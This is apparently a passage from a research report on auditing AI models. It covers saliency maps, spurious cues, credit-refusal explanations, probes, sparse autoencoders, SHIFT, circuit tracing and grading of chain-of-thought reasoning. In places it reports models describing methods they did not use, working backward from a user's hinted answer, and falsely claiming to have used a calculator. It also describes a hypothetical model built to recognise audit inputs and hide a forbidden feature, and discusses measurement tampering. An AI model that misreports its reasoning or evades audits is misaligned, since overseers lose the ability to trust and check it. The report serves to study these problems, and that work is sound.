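A heat map can look convincing but reveal very little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrawing the maps. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

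Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Two other methods were harder to judge. The positive and negative scores in their maps soon bore no relation to the originals, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a viewer could easily think that nothing had changed.

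*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. Its tests used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't make a method useless for every task. But in most photographs the labelled object also has the most prominent edges, so a map of the edges will look like a good explanation even if it doesn't show what drove the decision.

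### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one category of training images. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In a counterfactual test, they then added the cue to images from other categories. A model counted as relying on the cue if this changed its answer to the cue's category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

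They then compared heat maps from four methods on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. An auditor who already suspected the tag could therefore have seen it in the maps. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against that ideal map, so the auditor might have flagged a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

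An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps of those images would not reveal the problem, though their figures are less decisive. For hand X-rays, the similarity between maps from tag-reliant and normal models was 0.75 for one method but 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three, so the maps did differ. However, two sound models can also produce different maps, and an auditor seldom has a model known to be sound for comparison.

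The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
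| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

People who saw heat maps gave a normal classifier a 4, so the maps were a mild warning. But people rejected the bad classifier only when they had been told about possible shortcuts and had scores for named concepts. With that method, somebody has to name a shortcut before the program can score it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain information that people can't see. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then used 70 models of each kind to train another program to tell from a heat map which kind had produced it, and tested the program on the rest. On images of simple shapes, it was right 72–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better (84–90%) on images from the affected category that didn't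 contain the cue, which are what an unsuspecting auditor would have. But building such a program takes dozens of models already known to rely on the cue, so the method can't yet find a cue that nobody has thought of.

### Decisions based on meaningless pixels

Some explanations look like nonsense because the model relied on meaningless features of the input. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest part of an image that a network would still classify confidently. Their program repeatedly blanks out the pixel that matters least to the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 50 out of 1,024) were enough on average for 99% confidence.

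When the researchers kept only the top 5% of pixels in each image, three types of network were still right 92–95% of the time, about as often as on whole images. Four people who classified 100 of these images averaged 19.2% accuracy, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, networks could classify an image with 90% confidence from an average of about 9% of its pixels. These pixels were often in the background. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

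New networks trained only on the selected pixels also did well on test images reduced in the same way, and Carter and colleagues took this as proof that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. That may be too strong, because a network that had seen the whole image chose the pixels, and its choice could reveal the answer. Even if the selected pixels are enough for a network to classify an image, it may normally use other pixels. A second network of the same design got only 25.8% of images right when given the pixels the first had selected.

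Still, a faithful heat map for a network like this might be a scatter of dots that no one could interpret. Developers who choose an explanation method because its maps look sensible may choose one that hides the problem.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

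Lenders must still give applicants the reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the abstract of CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons for refusals. KPMG reports that a separate rule drops denial reasons from the data lenders collect on small-business loans, but that doesn't affect what lenders must tell applicants. An earlier CFPB ruling, described in FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, held lenders responsible for refusal notices even when another company supplies the model.

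The July changes do affect other uses a lender might have for attribution. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. That removes one legal reason to check whether a postcode is a proxy for such a group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticises the rule for weakening enforcement against discrimination.

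To write a notice, a lender can score the inputs and report the ones that hurt the applicant most. Which ones those are depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with either all applicants or those who only just passed. On the earlier scorecard, which has a cut-off of 530, an applicant with high debt and no missed payments scores 520. If applicants resemble the bank's past borrowers, this one is about 64 points below average on debt and 2 below average on missed payments, so the main reason for the refusal is high debt. The applicants who only just passed scored 540. They also had high debt, but they had missed a payment. Compared with them, the applicant lost no points on debt and 20 points for having a clean record, so an accurate notice would have to say that the bank refused the loan because the applicant had always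 paid on time. This would baffle the customer, but a validator who read a few such notices would find the fault in the scorecard.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, tested whether explanation tools identify what drives credit models. Seven companies applied their tools to the same models, which the researchers had built with real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers also tested open-source tools, including SHAP, according to a shorter paper with the same title.

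Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability. A tool had fidelity if it reliably identified inputs that relate to the model's decisions. Tools were consistent if they picked the same inputs, and usable if people could act on the results, for instance to improve their chances of getting a loan. The study covered refusal notices, checks for discrimination, and the effects of changing economic conditions. In each area, some tools identified relevant information about the model, but no tool was best at everything.

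A lender therefore can't assume that a tool that works well for one purpose will also give accurate reasons for refusals. Agreement between two tools is weak evidence that they are right, since both may have the same flaw. A counterfactual test, which changes the inputs a tool identifies and checks whether the decision changes, is more informative.

### Suspects that need confirming

Supporters of attribution can reply that it only has to identify suspect inputs, which other tests can then confirm. The most convincing studies used it this way. Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the source tag from one picture to another, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped X-ray markers that their heat maps had highlighted. If the follow-up test is quick, a false alarm wastes little time. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also found attribution useful for confirming a visible cue that the auditor already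 suspects, as long as the auditor uses images containing the cue and scores the inputs for the category it goes with.

Follow-up tests deal well with false alarms, but they don't help with shortcuts that attribution misses, because the auditor then has nothing to follow up. Suppose 30 of every 100 models rely on a shortcut, and that attribution and follow-up tests together catch 18 of them and never wrongly flag a sound model. Of the 82 models that pass, 12 still rely on a shortcut, or about 15%. That is half the original rate, so a pass is useful evidence but far from proof that a model is sound.

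Shortcuts such as blur and contrast are especially likely to be among those 12. They affect large parts of an image, so the heat map may have no bright spot to investigate. Attribution also can't score something that was never an input, such as the guarantees behind the faulty scorecard.

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, with words hidden or values taken from other applicants. A dishonest vendor could build a model that recognises these cases and scores them without the forbidden input it uses for real applicants. A bank that doesn't trust the vendor should therefore also run counterfactual tests with realistic applications.

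## Examining a network's internal features

A dishonest vendor would find it harder to fool an auditor who has the network's weights, because the auditor can record what the network calculates for both real and artificial applicants. Interpretability researchers have three main tools for this. A probe shows what information a network contains. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's activity into parts that people may be able to name. Ablation switches off part of the network to show what the output depends on.

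### Probes

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). This list is the layer's activation vector. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the vector. To build one, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, records the vector **x** at one layer, and fits

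P(property | **x**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *b*)).

The researcher trains only the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe does well on new texts, the layer contains information about the property that a weighted sum can extract. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

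A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose two networks each reduce a hospital scan to two numbers: *d*, which measures how cloudy the lungs are, and *m*, which is 1 if the scan has a scanner mark and 0 if not. The first network's score for disease is 4*d*, and the second's is *d* + 3*m*. A probe for the mark is right every time in both networks. But setting *m* to zero lowers the second network's score by 3 on every marked scan and never changes the first's. This is why Zech and colleagues had to resample their training data after finding that a network could name the hospital from an X-ray.

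A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. Suppose a network stores two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the mark is present exactly when they are equal. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the marked scans from the others, so a linear probe fails, but a later layer could still work out whether the mark is present. A more complicated probe could detect the mark, though it might also calculate things from the vector that the network never calculates.

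### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only build a probe for a property they have thought of. They would prefer a list of everything the network represents, but they can't get one by studying its neurons (the individual units in each layer), because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons.

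A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a long list:

**x** = *f*₁(**x**)**v**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**(**x**).

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how active that feature is on this text. The constant **b** is the same for every text, and **ε**(**x**) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers train the autoencoder on a large amount of ordinary text to make

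‖**ε**(**x**)‖² + *λ* Σ |*f*ᵢ(**x**)|

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero on any one text, and a larger *λ* leaves fewer of them active. Nobody has to label anything. If a nurse's biography produces a vector equal to 2 times a "nursing" direction plus 1.5 times a "female" direction, a good autoencoder will list those as two separate features.

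Training produces features without names. To name one, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and checks which words become less likely when the feature is turned off. Some features never get a convincing name, and the error term can't be named. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as there were numbers in each vector, and these still left 1–15% of the variation in the vectors unexplained.

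### Ablation and patching

To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a researcher changes the feature and lets the network finish its calculation. Ablation usually sets the feature to zero or to its average value. Patching gives it the value it has on a different input. For example, a model that reads "The teacher" should continue with "is", and one that reads "The teachers" should continue with "are". Let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of a feature *a* is then

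effect of *a* = *m*("The teacher", with *a* set to its value on "The teachers") − *m*("The teacher").

If this number is large, the model depends on that feature to choose the verb.

Patching is a counterfactual test inside the network, so one feature can hide the effect of removing another, just as one cue in an image can hide the effect of removing another cue. Setting features to zero can also put the network in a state that no real text would produce.

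Running the network separately for each of many thousands of features takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effects from slopes. If a feature's activity is 2, and *m* rises by 0.3 for each unit of extra activity, then switching the feature off should lower *m* by about 0.6. A program can calculate the slopes for all the features together. The estimate is inaccurate if the slope changes as the activity changes, so Marks and colleagues combined slopes from ten points between the feature's original and final activity.

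### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and ablation together in SHIFT, the small experiment mentioned at the start of this report. Their data came from professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a rule based on either gender or profession was right every time. To check the results, they kept a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

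They trained a simple classifier on the activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the person's profession only 61.9% of the time. From these two figures we can work out how it did on each kind of person. Let *a* be its accuracy about profession on male professors and female nurses, and *c* its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the second pair, an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender, so

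(*a* + *c*)/2 = 0.619 and (*a* + 1 − *c*)/2 = 0.874,

which gives *a* = 99.3% and *c* = 24.5%. The classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people in its training set and wrong about three quarters of the others.

The researchers then used only the training biographies, not the balanced set, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, and kept the 67 that contributed most. They judged whether each one was relevant to telling a professor from a nurse. One was active on words like "nursing", which is fair evidence. But 55 of the 67 concerned gender. One of those was active on women's names, and another had no clear pattern of activity but made words such as "himself" and "beard" more likely.

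The list is itself an audit finding, because it shows that the classifier depends heavily on gender. The researchers then corrected the classifier by setting the 55 features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the final layer on the same biased biographies, with those features still off. The table compares the results with several alternatives. A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50% of the time on the balanced set.

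| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck (a rival method) | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
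| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

People who had seen no balanced data chose features just as effectively as a program that had the balanced labels. After retraining, the corrected classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data from the start. The researchers gave up on choosing neurons by hand because hardly any had a recognisable meaning, and even choosing neurons with the balanced data gave much worse results than using features.

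The same algebra shows that accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3% to 92.5% after the correction, then rose to 95.1% after retraining. An auditor who could test only those two groups would have concluded that SHIFT had damaged a nearly perfect classifier.

The researchers may have used informative data after all. To name the features, they read passages from a huge collection of general text, which must mention some male nurses. Marks expects the training biographies would have been enough, since a feature active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. Those biographies alone could not strictly rule out a feature that tracks female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but that would be an odd thing for a network to represent.

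A more serious reservation is that the task was easy. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. An auditor would have to suspect gender before trying this, but anyone who read a few of the training biographies would.

Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a standard test for autoencoders. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the score as

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − original accuracy),

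where the ideal comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended property. By this measure, removing the 55 features in the original experiment scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and removing the 55 neurons scored 0.44. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a new way of training autoencoders that beat the standard one on this test at every level of sparsity, using a slightly larger version of Pythia. The score measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates two known properties, which is easier than noticing an unknown one.

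### When the features are as ambiguous as the answers

Marks has explained why SHIFT would probably fail to distinguish the earlier pair of models, one of which reports what is true and the other what well-informed people believe. Suppose an auditor lists the features that matter most to one of the models and finds one that is active on "Paris is the capital of France" and inactive on "Lyon is the capital of France". That feature might track either truth or belief. Both kinds of feature would be active on the same statements wherever people can check the facts, so the auditor would have to tell apart two features that behave identically, which may be as hard as telling apart the two models.

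The difficulty comes from how researchers name features. They look at which inputs activate a feature and which outputs it promotes, which is a behavioural test of a small part of the network. Marks suggests also studying how a feature interacts with other features. For instance, if the supposed truth feature were computed partly from features about how much the questioner knows, that would be a reason to doubt its name.

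Marks thinks that measurement tampering, as in the example of the vault and its camera, may be an easier case. A model that predicts what the camera will show must represent the camera whatever plan it is evaluating, while a model that predicts whether the diamond is safe has much less need to. The auditor could therefore look for features about cameras, switch them off and see whether the answer changes. People can recognise a camera feature far more easily than they can distinguish truth from belief. Marks thinks solving this case would be almost as useful as solving the general one, because a method that catches tampered sensors would deal with many of the same dangers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a set of test problems for measurement tampering.

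A sound model could also use the camera as evidence, since a picture of the diamond usually means that the diamond is there. Finding that the answer depends on the camera would therefore not be enough to show that the model is unsound. The auditor would need cases where other evidence conflicts with the camera image, such as a plan that involves covering the lens, and would have to check whether the camera features still decide the answer. That experiment is harder, but the auditor at least knows which features to study.

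### Tracing a calculation from step to step

SHIFT lists features but doesn't show how they combine. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following features through a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

The researchers trained a replacement for the network's neurons that used 30 million features, many of which people could name. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. It adds correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong and drops the minor contributions. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a diagram. Because the diagram describes the replacement, not the original model, they test the diagram by suppressing or swapping the same features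 in the original.

The researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was also connected directly to Austin, so an auditor would have to conclude that the answer came from both two-step reasoning and a remembered association.

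Researchers described to a model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the ribs and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented. A device reviewer would like to have this kind of evidence, though the case was a textbook one. In another case, a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the diagram whether it had weighed one diagnosis against another.

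On other prompts, the model described a different method from the one it had used. To add 36 and 59, one group of features produced a rough total, near 92. Another group used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add by a separate process that did not teach it to describe its own method.

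In another case, the model worked backwards from a user's hint. The problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the diagram showed that it got this by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested other answers, its written steps led to those instead. When the problem needed the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it got 8 whatever the hint was.

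Changing the hint was enough to show that the answer depended on it, and anyone could do that without looking inside the network. Tracing also showed how the hint entered the written calculation. In a version of the problem without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Tracing helped here too, because the diagram showed no sign of any calculation, although the method might have missed one.

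These examples were chosen because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. It doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, so it can't show why the model paid attention to the hint. In the mathematical examples, the researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often won't have. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding one diagram takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of tens of words. Models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

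### Comparisons with simpler methods

For several years, researchers judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used their 113 questions to test whether autoencoders help with a practical task. For each question, they selected up to 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two kinds of text, and trained a probe on those alone. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods that used the raw activation vectors. They then tested whether a researcher who picked the most promising method for each question would do better if the autoencoder probes were among the options.

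Given the choice, a researcher with plenty of data would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and average performance would have dropped slightly. Autoencoders also didn't help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong. Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the situation auditors care about most.

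One of these failures shows how a feature's name can mislead an auditor about what the feature detects. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC was 0.64 because the feature was inactive on the French phrase.

The autoencoders did expose a shortcut in one data set, a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature active mainly on punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But an ordinary probe also revealed this shortcut. They trained it to separate the two kinds of text, ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and saw that it was most active on punctuation. Although this way of looking for an unknown cue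 requires few resources, a single probe blends all the cues together, while an autoencoder can list several separately.

In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one autoencoder feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe on those that seemed to have the wrong label. However, the researchers decided which labels were wrong by a vote among three language models.

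Several early results in favour of autoencoders disappeared when the researchers improved the methods they were comparing them with. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of data sets. When the autoencoder probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could too. In a post titled *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers say that this happened repeatedly during the project, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

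Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, after trying to use autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Work from 2026 hasn't changed this picture much. In October, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presented a new kind of autoencoder that beat the available alternatives on a standard set of tests but was only marginally better on the 113 questions.

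Most of these comparisons gave the probes labelled examples of the property they were meant to detect. An auditor looking for an unsuspected shortcut has no such examples, so the results are stronger evidence against using autoencoders to detect known problems than against using them as SHIFT did.

### Detectors that flag everything

Medical researchers have begun to use similar tools on X-ray models. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, offer free software with more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts, including probes and programs that group similar patients. Most of the methods they tested need only a network's embeddings, which are the activation vectors it produces for each image. The software looks for information about an attribute *A*, such as the patient's sex, that remains in the embeddings *E* among patients with the same diagnosis *Y*. In symbols, it tests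 whether

*I*(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0,

where *I* is the amount of information that *E* and *A* share once *Y* is known.

Cajas and colleagues tested 12 detectors on sets of artificial embeddings, some with a shortcut built in and some without. Three detectors flagged every set that had no shortcut. Four others never flagged anything, however strong the shortcut was, because they rely on information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Only the other five could distinguish sets with a shortcut from sets without one.

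Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between detectors, and found no false alarms when they required at least 7 of the 12 to flag a shortcut. Since three detectors always raise an alarm and four never do, that rule requires four of the other five to agree. It missed the weakest shortcut they planted, which only 5 of the 12 flagged. With longer embeddings of 512 numbers per image, two of those other five also flagged every data set without a shortcut, so at least five detectors raised a false alarm on each one.

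This makes the results on real X-rays harder to interpret. Cajas and colleagues examined networks on two collections of chest X-rays, and found evidence in both that the embeddings contained the patient's sex, age and race. Ordinary probes also detected sex. They didn't detect race, but several other methods did, and the researchers suggest that the networks store race in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The earlier example with two numbers shows that this is possible. But without the three detectors that always flag, only 2 of 10 flagged race in one collection, and 3 or 4 of 10 in the other. One of the detectors that flagged the real images most often is also one of the two that fail when embeddings have 512 numbers, and at least one of the networks produces embeddings with 768.

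Cajas and colleagues also warn that finding an attribute in the embeddings doesn't show that a model relies on it or that patients are harmed. To show that a diagnosis depends on the patient's sex, an auditor would still have to remove that information from the embeddings or change the image.

### When looking inside is worth the cost

Marks argues that researchers should save interpretability for faults that a model's behaviour can't reveal. If developers can produce and recognise the bad behaviour, they can usually train it away by ordinary methods, and methods that depend on understanding the network seldom do better. The disappointing comparisons with probes fit this argument, because the researchers in those comparisons had plenty of labelled examples.

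Interpretability is more likely to help when developers can't get the examples they need or can't judge the model's answers. Suppose every X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it from another. Getting images that break the link between hospital and diagnosis might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Even then, Marks advises developers to try harder to get better data first, because that is often simpler.

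The argument is more persuasive about correcting known faults than about finding new ones. Many models have faults that a simple test would reveal if anyone thought to run it. A list of internal features could prompt such a test, as heat maps did for the X-ray side markers, and a wrong suggestion would waste only the time spent checking it. Grouped heat maps and an ordinary probe run over general text can also suggest tests, so an autoencoder needs to find cues that they miss to justify its extra expense.

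In the cases Marks considers most promising, behaviour can't reveal a fault, so it also can't confirm that an interpretability method has found one. Marks and colleagues knew that SHIFT had worked because they had a balanced set of biographies to check it on. An auditor who needed SHIFT would have no such set, and would have to rely on how well the method had done in experiments where someone else knew the answer. In the experiment that made SHIFT well known, the wrong features were women's names and words like "beard", which almost anyone would have recognised.

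## Checking the written reasoning of language models

Auditors need special tools to study a network's internal features, but anyone can read a model's chain of thought. An auditor can ask whether its steps are valid and, separately, whether they produced the answer. A model may write a sound argument that had no effect on its answer, or it may accurately report the bad reasoning it used.

Bad reasoning can still reach the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The digits 1 to 9 can form 720 fractions like these, in which the second digit on top matches the first digit underneath, not counting ones like 22/22. Crossing out the matching digits works for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A pupil tested only on those four would get full marks, but a teacher who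 read the working would see the mistake.

Real pupils also reach right answers through misunderstandings. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how well AI tutors notice this, two types of question accounted for 71% of such answers. One was (−8) − (−5). Some pupils reasoned that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative", so they wrote −3, which is correct. The same reasoning would give −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the answer is 3. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can choose numbers that expose them, but has to read the working to find a mistake that nobody expects.

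### Grading each step

In step-by-step grading, a person or another model marks each step of a solution separately, using a clear rule for what counts as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, look for the first step that commits to a false claim. They don't count trying an approach and abandoning it as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way. Even with training, people find this hard. In a pilot study with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% on exactly where the first one was.

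Developers also train models to grade steps. These "process reward models" read the problem and the solution so far, and estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that step *i* is correct. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the estimates:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Ten steps with an estimate of 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one estimate drops to 0.2, the score drops to 0.18.

The training requires many marked steps, and paying experts to mark them is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step, and to mark the step as good if most of the attempts reach the right answer. But this method would give top marks to crossing out the sixes in 16/64, because the result, 1/4, is correct. A grader trained this way can learn to approve the invalid steps that an auditor wants to catch.

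General-purpose models can grade reasoning steps without special training, but they make many mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four fairly small recent models on solutions with known faults. The models judged 70–82% of steps correctly and identified the first error 58–66% of the time. Giving them the right answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

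### How often right answers have flawed reasoning

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with vision, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 207 picture quizzes for doctors from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But its explanation was flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right, most often because it had misread the picture.

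*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state the general rule behind each of a set of puzzles, and compared their answers with the rules the designers had intended. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. When the models received the grids as text, some were as accurate as people or better, but they were more likely than people to state a rule based on a superficial pattern that happened to fit. When they received images, their accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models understood the puzzles in text and understated it in images.

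*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, January 2026) reports a much higher rate of flawed reasoning. The study covered 10,734 chains of thought from three small models, which answered school mathematics questions, science questions, and general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. By the study's measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

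The measure works as follows. Three other language models mark each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. The chain's score is the average over its steps, and a score below 0.8 counts as flawed. What this means in practice depends on the chain's length:

| Steps in the chain | One step partly flawed | One step wrong | Two steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75, flawed | 0.50, flawed | 0, flawed |
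| 4 | 0.88, passes | 0.75, flawed | 0.50, flawed |
| 5 | 0.90, passes | 0.80, passes | 0.60, flawed |
| 10 | 0.95, passes | 0.90, passes | 0.80, passes |

A ten-step argument can thus pass with two false steps that its conclusion rests on, while a four-step argument fails because of one false remark that doesn't affect the conclusion. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missing flaws and raising false alarms. The three judges agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they could all be making the same mistakes. The result is best read as the share of right answers whose reasoning these judges considered seriously flawed. It is still worrying for anyone who plans to use such small models unsupervised. Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning usually made their scores worse.

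Stronger models do considerably better. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave models definitions from an international standard, some altered to make them wrong, and asked whether each was correct and why. For each model, the researchers then read the explanations for 100 correct verdicts, covering 50 original definitions and 50 altered ones. The table shows how often the explanation was wrong.

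| Model | Genuine definitions | Altered definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 0% |

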